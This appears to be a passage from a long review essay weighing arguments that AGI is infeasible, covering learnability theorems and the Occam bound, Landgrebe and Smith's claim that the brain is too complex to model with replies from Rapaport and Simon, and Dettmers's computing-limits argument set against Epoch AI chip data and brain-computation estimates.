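First, people have small working memories, so they carry out long procedures on paper, and the paper can go into the training data. These written steps can make a rule much easier to learn. Take the earlier rule about the bits in positions 3, 17 and 802, where a nearly right guess does no better than chance. Suppose a person works through the string from left to right, keeping a running count on paper that changes only when one of those positions holds a 1. Each has an even chance of holding a 1 in any given string, so ten worked examples will reveal all three positions more than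 99% of the time.

The other obstacle is that people may not carry out arbitrary procedures. They mostly use procedures that someone has taught them or written down, or close variants. A person can compute a hash function by hand, but only by following published instructions, which a machine can also follow. Guerzhoy suggests that human procedures too complex to learn from their results alone probably already exist as computer code, but he admits that no such code exists for human behaviour as a whole.

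A repaired proof would therefore need a behaviour that people can produce without private information. The process behind it must be one that nobody has written down and that no fast learner could recover from examples, even with people's notes and explanations. Tact and good judgement might be candidates, since people exercise both without being able to state the rules. But nobody has proved that either is unlearnable, and a proof would first need a mathematical definition of tactful behaviour. Guerzhoy regards the lack of a precise definition of "human-like" as a basic barrier to any proof of this kind.

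### Enough data, too many programs

Van Rooij and colleagues include the number of examples among the resources that become astronomical as situations get more complex. Guerzhoy sees an implicit comparison with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting how often short sequences of words occur. These models do need an enormous amount of data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences, and the model learns nothing about a sequence missing from its training data.

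But learning in general doesn't need exponentially many examples. A standard result called the *Occam bound* shows that the number required grows only in proportion to the length of the program. The argument takes a few lines:

1. Call a program bad if it is wrong in more than a share ε of situations. The probability that a bad program gets N random examples right is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN).
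2. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs of at most K bits.
3. So the probability that *any* bad program gets all N examples right is less than 2^(K+1) × e^(−εN).
4. To keep this probability below η, it is enough to have N ≥ ((K + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / ε.

With that many examples, any program of permitted length that fits all of them is almost certainly a good one. If K is 10¹² bits, enough to store a neural network with about 60 billion parameters at 16 bits each, then 1% error requires about 7 × 10¹³ examples. Reducing η to one in a million for greater certainty adds only about 1,400 examples.

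The number of candidate programs grows very differently.

| Longest program allowed (bits) | Examples needed for 1% error | Programs to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 35,000 | about 10¹⁵¹ |
| 1 million | about 70 million | about 10^(301,000) |
| 1 trillion | about 7 × 10¹³ | about 10^(300 billion) |

So 35,000 examples contain enough information to identify a good 500-bit program, but trying all the candidates would outlast the universe. The hardness in the Ingenia Theorem is of this kind, where the examples can be enough to determine the answer even though no one has a fast way to find it.

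The bound assumes that some program fits the data perfectly, but people don't behave consistently enough for that. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives more general bounds. If a perfect program exists, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to a measure of how flexible the class of programs is, divided by the permitted error. If none exists, the divisor is the square of the permitted excess over the best program's error, so at 1% the requirement is up to about a hundred times larger, though still not exponential. A learner with limited time may need more examples than these bounds suggest, and it would already be hard to collect 7 × 10¹³ situations, each paired with what a person did.

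Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar separate three questions that people often confuse: whether a type of model can represent the solution, whether a finite sample is enough to identify it, and whether a realistic amount of computation can find it. They illustrate the third with a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a neural network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which can only be on or off. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights makes this network fit a given set of examples.

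That theorem would have been badly wrong as a forecast, because engineers now train networks with billions of parameters. They avoid Blum and Rivest's problem rather than solve it quickly. They use units that respond gradually, so that small adjustments to the weights give useful feedback, make the network larger than strictly necessary, and accept an imperfect fit. As Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar point out, this worst-case result leaves practical cases open, but it shows that a good set of weights can exist without any guarantee of finding it. The Ingenia Theorem supports a similar warning about programs for human behaviour.

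Hirahara, whose hardness result the Ingenia Theorem relies on, has also studied when learning is easy. In 2025 Hirahara and Nanashima showed that efficient inductive inference, which means predicting how a sequence will continue, is possible for a very broad range of sources if problems with quickly checkable solutions are easy *on average*. This is further evidence that the obstacle to learning is computation. They also showed, without any unproved assumption, that the sources for which efficient prediction is possible are roughly those that a fast program can compress as it reads them. Human writing compresses well, so fast methods can find at least some of its structure. The NP-hardness of the general problem doesn't settle how much of human thought has this kind of structure, which is an empirical question.

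### Matching people without imitating them

Even a fully repaired proof would be about human-like behaviour, since AI-by-Learning counts a response as a success only if people might give it. A machine can therefore fail by being too capable. Asked to multiply two 50-digit numbers in one second, a person will say it can't be done, laugh or guess wildly. A calculator gives the right answer and so fails by this standard. But on easier questions, which some people answer correctly and others don't, a machine that is always correct counts as perfectly human-like, because people might give the same answers.

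AGI doesn't require this kind of imitation, because a system can learn to solve problems from signals other than human examples. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the results of games against itself, and a program that writes mathematical proofs can learn from whether a proof checker accepts them. Neither method is AI-by-Learning, because neither relies on samples of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that such signals exist only for narrow tasks with clear rules, and that nobody has an equivalent checker for whether an apology is good. This is a reasonable doubt about how far the methods extend, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

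The proof does not rule out human-level AI, whether D means human behaviour or data from any source. If D means human behaviour, the theorem doesn't cover systems that reach human-level results by other routes. Defenders of the proof could point out that it applies to labels of any kind, so learning correct answers from arbitrary examples is just as hard as learning human ones. That is true, but the theorem then covers those systems only in the sense in which it also covers ImageNet and the brightness of photographs.

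Imitating humans is the right standard for one purpose, replacing human participants in psychology experiments, where superhuman arithmetic doesn't help. The objections to the proof also apply to this use.

### Does the theorem refute inevitability?

Van Rooij and colleagues reject the claim that AGI is inevitable because they think inevitability requires a tractable procedure that provably finds the right program. That standard is too strict, because a procedure can be reliable in practice without a guarantee. Chip designers routinely check their circuits with programs that solve logic puzzles like the host's guest list, sometimes with millions of variables. These programs aren't guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time, and on some inputs they don't, but designers depend on them because the puzzles that come from real circuits are usually manageable.

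The gap that Guerzhoy identified also remains. Even if inevitability did require a guaranteed procedure, the guarantee would only have to cover human behaviour, whereas the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every source. The theorem therefore contradicts one argument for the claim that AGI is inevitable, but not the claim itself. That argument is that a sufficiently powerful general-purpose learner is certain to find any program that exists, given enough examples and a realistic amount of time.

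No one has yet proven that AGI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues about that. Companies might run out of money, governments might stop them, or researchers might never find the right inductive bias. People who say that AGI is bound to arrive need a better argument than "the program exists, so we will find it."

The theorem gives even less support to the claim that human-like AI is "astronomically unlikely" in the next few decades, since it has no bearing on how likely human behaviour is to resemble the worst case. Reading the proof might reasonably make someone a little more doubtful about AGI if they had never heard of unlearnable functions, but a reader who already knew Valiant's work would learn almost nothing new about the odds.

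None of these objections refutes van Rooij and colleagues' basic point that the existence of a program for human behaviour doesn't make it feasible to find one. A learning method isn't guaranteed to find such a program just because it is general and has plenty of data. Builders need a method whose biases suit the problems that people solve, and they can only find out whether they have one by building systems and testing them. Guerzhoy expects any demonstration of a system with human-level language to come before a formal proof that such a system is possible.

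## The argument that the brain is too complex to model

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a program for human behaviour exists but argue that nobody can find it in a realistic amount of time. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, don't accept that such a program exists. They deny that the brain is any kind of computer, and they think nobody will ever have the mathematics to make a computer do what a brain does. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they say that AGI is impossible, "and this means: not ever", and they say the same about a machine with the general intelligence of a crow.

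Slightly simplified, their argument runs as follows:

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system) in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
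5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps this core argument.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who think the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they say that faster computers won't help without a model to run on them. They separate *technical* impossibility, which only reflects today's technology, from *mathematical* impossibility, which no invention can remove, and they put AGI in the mathematical category. Their example of technical impossibility was controlled nuclear fusion that gives out more energy than it takes in. About four months after their book came out, an American laboratory got more energy from a fusion target than its lasers had delivered, though the lasers themselves used far more.

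### What makes a system complex

A mechanical watch has many parts, which makes it complicated but not complex. Landgrebe and Smith call it a *logic system* because we can predict its behavior with equations and rules. Complex systems have up to seven properties that make prediction harder, and organisms have all of them. The table follows Simon's (2024) summary in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* and adds everyday examples.

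| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | The parts change over time, and so do the kinds of part | On a high street, video shops close and phone repair shops open |
| Element-dependent interactions | The effect of one part on another depends on what each of them is | The same joke goes down differently depending on who tells it to whom |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic forces of physics act at once | Gravity pulls on a drop hanging from a tap while electrical attraction holds it there |
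| Non-ergodicity | One long history can differ from the average over many | A gambler goes broke at a game that enriches the average player |
| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling | Soup keeps churning as long as the stove is on |
| Context dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting | Passers-by join a crowd, which cheers at a parade but runs from a fire |
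| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start become large ones | Two pinballs launched almost identically soon part ways |

The strength of premise 4 depends on how one defines complexity. Rapaport points out that the book also describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. That definition makes premise 4 true automatically, but then the claim that the brain is complex needs an argument. If complexity is instead defined by the seven properties, the brain plausibly qualifies, but premise 4 itself needs an argument.

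The book's short argument is that anything a computer runs is a process in a logic system, so it can only model a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses what a model is made of with what it represents. A map can represent a river without being made of water. The book also makes a longer argument, going through the known mathematical methods one by one and explaining why each fails on complex systems. Simon finds this one much stronger and accepts premise 4 for the sake of argument.

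He cautions that when an equation can't be solved, an approximation may or may not be good enough, depending on how much accuracy the project needs. Nobody can write down a general formula for three bodies moving under each other's gravity, yet NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home. But NASA can't forecast the weather a month ahead.

### Data from a changing system

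Defenders of machine learning can reply that engineers no longer have to write the model by hand. They also cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, answer that these theorems don't show that training will find the right network. The theorems also assume a fixed function, whereas people and their surroundings keep changing.

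They explain the difficulty using *ergodicity*. A quantity X is ergodic if its average over one sufficiently long history equals its average over all possible histories, E[X]:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

In a gamble they take from Ole Peters, each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, then after 100 rounds a few players with enormous winnings raise the average to about £13,000, while the typical player has 52p.

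To apply this to machine learning, Landgrebe and Smith start from the quantity that training tries to make small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, each of the n examples pairs an input xᵢ with a right answer yᵢ, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is. Users care about the average error on the cases they will later use the model for. Learning theory connects this to the average error on the examples by assuming that the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour never satisfies this assumption, so good results in training and testing do not guarantee good performance later.

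The problem is real, and engineers call it distribution shift. A model of railway demand trained on commuter data up to 2019 would have been badly wrong in spring 2020, even if it had done well in tests on the older data.

Non-ergodicity alone isn't enough to support Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion. The gamble is non-ergodic, but anyone who knows its two multipliers and their probabilities can model it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems, which they say lack such regularity. Their conclusion therefore depends on that lack of regularity, and they have to show how much of human behaviour is irregular.

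A model may still work without a guarantee that it will. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds can usually drive in Lisbon because enough stays the same, even though the streets, the signs and the side of the road differ. Like models, people can learn only from the past, through their own experience or through evolution.

### Conversation as the test case

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the argument to conversation, which they regard as necessary for AGI. Even a robot that only carried rubbish would have to understand instructions and warnings. They described three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to converse:

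- Dialogue doesn't fit any known type of mathematical model. In particular, it lacks the *Markov property*, which a process has if its next step depends only on its present state.
- Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could ever collect enough of them.
- Speakers leave a lot unsaid, so a record of their words isn't enough to learn what they mean.

Suppose a woman tells her brother, "You were right about the boat." To answer well, he has to remember an argument from last summer, know whether she bought the boat, and notice whether she is amused or upset. A transcript of today's conversation contains little of this. After they talk it over, the same sentence would call for a different answer, because what they know and want has changed.

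The example supports the point about unsaid meaning better than it supports the other two. The enormous number of possible conversations rules out a table of stored replies, but, as with Block's machine, it doesn't rule out a compact procedure for producing them. Language models also choose each word using the whole conversation so far, up to a limit that is often hundreds of thousands of tokens, rather than the previous word alone.

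Their predictions have held up poorly. In 2019 they wrote that the learning methods that had worked for machine translation "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue". They also expected machines to master dialogue only in highly restricted contexts. OpenAI later built ChatGPT on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017 and tested mainly on translation. In their 2022 book, they wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed for a network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. ChatGPT came out less than four months later, and people now talk to such systems about almost anything. They also expected conversation programs to keep missing puns, which language models can now usually explain.

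In 2019 they said that a machine with AGI would have to converse on an open-ended range of topics without the human having to make special allowances. The Finnish experiment described earlier came fairly close to testing this, and about half of its judges failed to identify the machine even after long chats. But these were typed conversations between strangers, so they provide little evidence about the case of the brother and the boat.

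Landgrebe and Smith have replied that ChatGPT changed nothing. They consider it narrow AI because it computes likely continuations of text without understanding it, and can respond only on subjects its training material covers. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) notes that some people think language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of thinking, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and some deny that they have passed.

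But the appeal to understanding changes the original claim. The 2019 paper set consciousness aside and addressed only whether machines could interpret complex texts and converse with people. By that standard, language models are strong evidence against the prediction.

Landgrebe and Smith now describe language models as partial models of a complex system, and attribute many of their high test scores to contamination, where test material ends up in the training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, partly because models from several companies could reproduce some of its reference solutions from memory. That is a good reason to distrust the scores. But OpenAI also found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, including tests that rejected correct answers. Such flaws make models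 look worse than they are. Contamination also can't explain a solution to a problem that nobody had solved before, such as the November 2026 proofs about the permanent.

### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, thinks the book confuses the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems mathematically with the claim that no method for doing so can exist. The book's conclusion depends on the second claim, but he finds evidence only for the first.

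Alan Turing proved by contradiction that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no proof of the same kind. Rapaport notes that they write instead about "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model, and appeal to the pessimism of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

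Landgrebe and Smith come close to conceding this point in their 2026 paper. They say they don't claim that the dynamics of a complex system are uncomputable once known, only that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions. That is a claim about what people can find out, so it needs different evidence from a claim about what is mathematically possible.

Rapaport also doubts that the book considers every alternative. Landgrebe and Smith list three types of computable logic, and he names three more. He thinks the book's arguments count at most against statistical learning used on its own, and suggests combining it with explicitly programmed common sense, or raising a machine from "childhood" among people. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

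Rapaport's other main objection is that an imperfect model may be good enough. The book says that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that takes over complex tasks from people, and it asks for driverless cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. But human drivers aren't that reliable either, and people also miss puns and respond badly in emergencies. Rapaport adds that every useful model leaves things out. A balloonist who tried to follow each atom of gas would be worse off than one who knew only the temperature and pressure.

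Landgrebe and Smith answered that their argument doesn't depend on perfection, because nobody can model the intelligence of even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness. Their point about perfection is fair, since the book calls a model adequate if it meets the requirements its makers set. But their claim that no level of exactness is possible is hard to reconcile with their own description of language models as partial models. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they had already compared machine emulations of the mind to weather forecasts, which are partial emulations of the weather. Forecasts are useful even though they are often wrong in detail.

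When Rapaport asked what turbulence, one of the book's examples, had to do with cognition, they replied that blood flows turbulently in the brain and that the brain's electrical activity has similar features. Turbulence matters to anyone who wants to copy a brain in physical detail, but it is much less clear that a machine has to reproduce the brain's blood flow to do an accountant's job.

Rapaport's distinction between practical and logical impossibility doesn't settle whether AGI is feasible. If AGI required a model of the brain and nobody had the mathematics for one, AGI would be infeasible for now, though a later discovery might change that. The more important question is whether AGI requires such a model.

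### Does a general intelligence have to emulate a brain?

AGI has to handle the problems people can handle, but not necessarily the way a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition allows for this, since it also covers a machine that copes with problems in the human world about as well as people do. So premise 2 doesn't follow from the definition and needs separate support.

Landgrebe and Smith base their argument partly on the claim that human intelligence is the only sound starting point. Some researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Landgrebe and Smith object that this definition would count the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, as intelligent because it can reproduce in a compost heap. Their objection is a good reason to measure machines against people, but it doesn't justify copying human design.

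They also hold that engineers need a mathematical model that predicts what their product will do. But people built steam engines for about a century before anyone worked out the thermodynamics. The engineers who train language models likewise can't predict in detail what a model will write, and they didn't start from a model of the brain.

Even a project that set out to emulate a brain might not need to predict what any particular person will do. Simon compares brains to hurricanes. Forecasters can't say days ahead which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate one that behaves as real hurricanes do. Similarly, a simulated brain could be a typical human-level mind without making the same choices as anyone alive. Simon also mentions a 1980s drum machine that people made music with even though it couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

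Some physicists and philosophers argue that a computer could simulate a brain because it could in principle simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is an unproved conjecture, and that applying it would require specifying the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a strong practical objection to copying a brain particle by particle. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and wouldn't predict an open environment. But a person's life also follows only one course, and a simulated person who coped with life as well as a real one would be an AGI.

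Landgrebe and Smith could give up premise 2 and still argue that any AGI would have to cope with a world full of complex systems. Simon answers that people don't master those systems either. They can't predict rain a month ahead, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, and most investors fail to beat the stock market. People don't cope with such systems if coping means having adequate models of them, and if it means getting by on rules of thumb, nobody has shown that a computer can't do the same.

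Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never made the argument Simon attacked, and that people, unlike other animals, can apply their intelligence to any subject, place or time. Simon can accept the second point, because a person can think about any subject without being able to predict it. An engineer would still have to find rules of thumb that work as widely as human ones do, and Simon doesn't claim that anyone has.

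## Whether computing power is a practical limit

A machine can do the same work as a brain without copying it, but it needs enough computing power. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that engineers are about to run out of ways to get more. Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and works at the Allen Institute for AI, developed widely used methods for running large models on cheap hardware. He criticizes people who forecast AGI for treating computation as an abstract idea and forgetting that chips are physical.

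### Dettmers's argument

To compute anything useful, a chip has to bring data together and combine them into something new. Smaller transistors make combining data much more efficient but help much less with moving them. According to Dettmers, the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. He gives the example of caches, the small stores of memory close to a processor's arithmetic units. All the caches on a chip use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data sit further away. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers says it would be easy to make a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but most of that speed would be wasted because the memory couldn't supply data fast enough.

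He thinks the transformer, the network design behind current language models, is already close to the best that physics allows. It alternates between processing information locally and pooling information from further away, and he doesn't see a much simpler way to do either. He therefore expects little from new designs, though he doesn't calculate what the optimum would be.

Dettmers also claims that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources, so that each equal step needs several times as much as the last. Resources interfere with one another when concentrated in one place, and new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. In particle physics, for instance, experiments now cost billions of dollars and mostly rule theories out.

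For years, better GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, offset this cost. If the next step needs twice as much computation and chips do twice as much per dollar, spending stays level. Dettmers says this stopped when "GPUs maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". After that, chipmakers added features that each helped only once, such as special units for multiplying matrices (Tensor Cores), faster memory, and arithmetic on numbers of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. Shorter numbers reduce the work in each operation, but his own research suggests that going below 4 bits brings only trade-offs. He expected better ways of connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, nothing would offset the exponential cost, so he expected scaling to last "maybe one, maybe two more years".

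Dettmers's conclusion about AGI also depends on his definition, which includes physical work. He argues that robots improve with data much as language models do, but that data from the physical world cost too much to collect. This part of his argument doesn't apply to AGI defined only by cognitive ability. He calls physical work the largest sector of the economy, yet he says robotics will have little impact because factories are already automated and the remaining tasks aren't worth automating. His examples of those tasks are unloading a dishwasher and sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, but he doesn't mention nursing, plumbing or building. Even a lack of demand for household robots wouldn't show that building them is infeasible.

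Dettmers thinks AI is useful. A month after the essay, he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that a model had written over 95% of the essay from his dictated thoughts.

### Did chips stop improving in 2018?

The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The analysis behind that figure found that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar.

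The P100 is a slightly unfair starting point, because it came out before 2018 and had no Tensor Cores. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, already had Tensor Cores, 16-bit arithmetic and fast memory. In Epoch AI's data, a dollar spent on GB300 chips in late 2025 bought about 3.6 times as much performance as a dollar spent on A100s in late 2023. This gain can't come from using shorter numbers, because Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

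So Dettmers is wrong that performance per dollar peaked around 2018. The gains come in spurts, though, so a slow period can look like a peak. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300.

A better defence of Dettmers is that these figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which he thinks are misleading because memory can't keep up with arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI released an Inference Performance Index, which, according to its *AI chips*, takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used the index to estimate that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew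 only 2.6-fold. On this evidence, the memory bottleneck has eased faster than raw speed has grown. But Dettmers had allowed for a last round of gains from better racks, and Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

### Unused capacity and cheaper methods

Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California San Diego and leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied with an essay called "Yes, AGI Can Happen", which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu says that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that systems answering users' requests often use less than 10%. He expects better software and 4-bit training to recover much of the rest. He also says that current models lag behind the available hardware, because companies trained them on older chips and had yet to use clusters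 of more than 100,000 of the newest ones.

There is unused capacity, but it is limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100%, which nobody expects, would give five times as much useful computation. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020, so even perfect software would add only about one year of growth. In NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, training a large model with 4-bit numbers ran 1.9 times as fast as with 8-bit numbers, but Dettmers had already counted 4-bit arithmetic as the last of the one-off features.

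Fu's point that models lag behind hardware is more damaging to Dettmers, who judged the improvements of 2025 unimpressive and thought Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. If those models reflected older hardware, they were poor evidence about what newer hardware could do. Dettmers also dismisses gains as one-off, but much of the progress in chips has come from a long series of changes that each helped once, so he has to show that the series has ended. He makes a reasonable case for number formats but only asserts it for most of the other improvements.

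In a January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, the two men still disagreed about hardware but agreed that agents were already useful. Fu said agents could now help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that control what a chip does. He regarded this as some of the hardest programming. Better kernels use more of a chip's capacity, so AI may itself help to recover what now goes unused.

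Better methods have contributed more than better chips to making AI cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Chips improve by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so even when the cost falls ninefold, about a sixfold drop must come from better training, smaller models, more efficient software and lower profit margins.

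This weakens Dettmers's claim that only better hardware could have offset the growing cost of progress. It doesn't prove that new abilities will become affordable at the same rate, because engineers can train a small model on the output of a large one that already has an ability, which is easier than reaching that ability for the first time.

### How much computation does a mind need?

Whether computing power will run out before AGI also depends on how much AGI needs. The human brain gives a rough guide. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He warned that the software might be very hard to create.

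Carlsmith's main method was to count signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Neurons fire on average 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, with 10¹⁵ in the middle. As a check, he compared small parts of the nervous system with programs that do similar work, such as the retina with software that detects edges and movement. Scaling the computation in these programs up to the whole brain gave broadly similar figures.

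In a 2015 blog post, Dettmers estimated about 10²¹ FLOP per second, a million times as much. He counted processing inside each neuron as well as signals between neurons. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, can produce electrical spikes of their own and combine signals before the rest of the cell responds. Dettmers therefore compared a single neuron to a network with several layers.

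Later research gave this comparison some support. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of one detailed simulated neuron from the cortex, and they needed five to eight layers to do so accurately. Running a network of that size for every neuron in the brain would take roughly 10²¹ FLOP per second. But a mind may require far less than matching the exact timing of every spike, just as someone can copy what a calculator does without simulating the voltage in each of its wires. Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's performance needs more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

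These rates describe running a brain. Multiplying them by the time a person spends learning gives an estimate of the computation needed to *train* one. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, the total is about 10³⁰ FLOP.

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025. Few companies publish such figures, but if the fivefold yearly growth continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table compares the estimates with Grok 4's training run and adds a rough cost. The cost covers only the chips, assuming they are bought at average late-2025 prices and run 16-bit arithmetic for four years at the 20% utilisation Fu describes.

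| What the estimate counts | Total FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years of one brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | about 10²⁴ | one five-hundredth | about $430,000 |
| 30 years of one brain at 10²¹ FLOP per second | about 10³⁰ | 2,000 times | about $430 billion |
| Every animal's nervous system since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ times | about $4.5 × 10²² |

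If Carlsmith's estimate is right, companies passed a human lifetime's worth of computation years ago. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. At 20% utilisation, it could do 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour. Yet the best systems still do worse than people at some cognitive work, such as the workplace automation tasks described earlier. Either the estimate is too low, or current training methods get much less out of each operation than a child's brain does. In the second case, developers lack better training methods rather than computing power, though more computing power might compensate.

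Dettmers's higher estimate would put a lifetime of learning out of reach for now, since Colossus 2 would need about a century to do the computation. But if training runs kept growing fivefold a year, one would reach the required 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030. The chips for that run would cost about 11 times what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year, based on the nearly $10 billion that Josh You reports for the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

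### Counting evolution's work

Counting only thirty years of learning leaves out the work evolution did in shaping the brain, which may be most of the total. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, also for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation would be needed to repeat that work. Most animals with neurons are tiny, and the most common are worms. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, each with a nervous system performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, or 10²⁵ FLOP per second altogether. A little over 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first neurons appeared, so the total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

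If AGI required that much computation, it would be infeasible for a very long time. But the figure assumes that engineers must repeat everything evolution did, including the lives of countless worms whose nervous systems contributed nothing to human intelligence. Natural selection also gets very little information from each life, mainly how many offspring an animal leaves, whereas training adjusts billions of parameters after every batch of examples. Engineers can also copy good designs directly and start from what people have already written down. The evolutionary figure is probably much too high and is mainly useful as a pessimistic extreme. It would be too low only if intelligence evolved on Earth through exceptional luck.

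### Physics, power, chips and money

Dettmers writes that further scaling will become "physically infeasible". The phrase combines limits set by the laws of physics, which no amount of money can change, with shortages of power stations or memory chips, which last only until someone builds more.

The best-known physical limit is Landauer's. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

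E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum for erasing one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so each operation uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 250 million times the one-bit minimum. An ordinary arithmetic operation erases many bits, but even if it erases a thousand, the H100 still uses about 250,000 times the minimum energy.

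Evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP illustrates the size of this gap. Running them on H100s would take as much energy as humanity uses in about 100 million years. At the Landauer limit, with one bit erased per operation, it would take about half a year's worth. Nobody knows how to build chips anywhere near that limit, and Dettmers's point about moving data is one reason to doubt that anyone will soon. But the laws of physics leave room for chips to improve a great deal.

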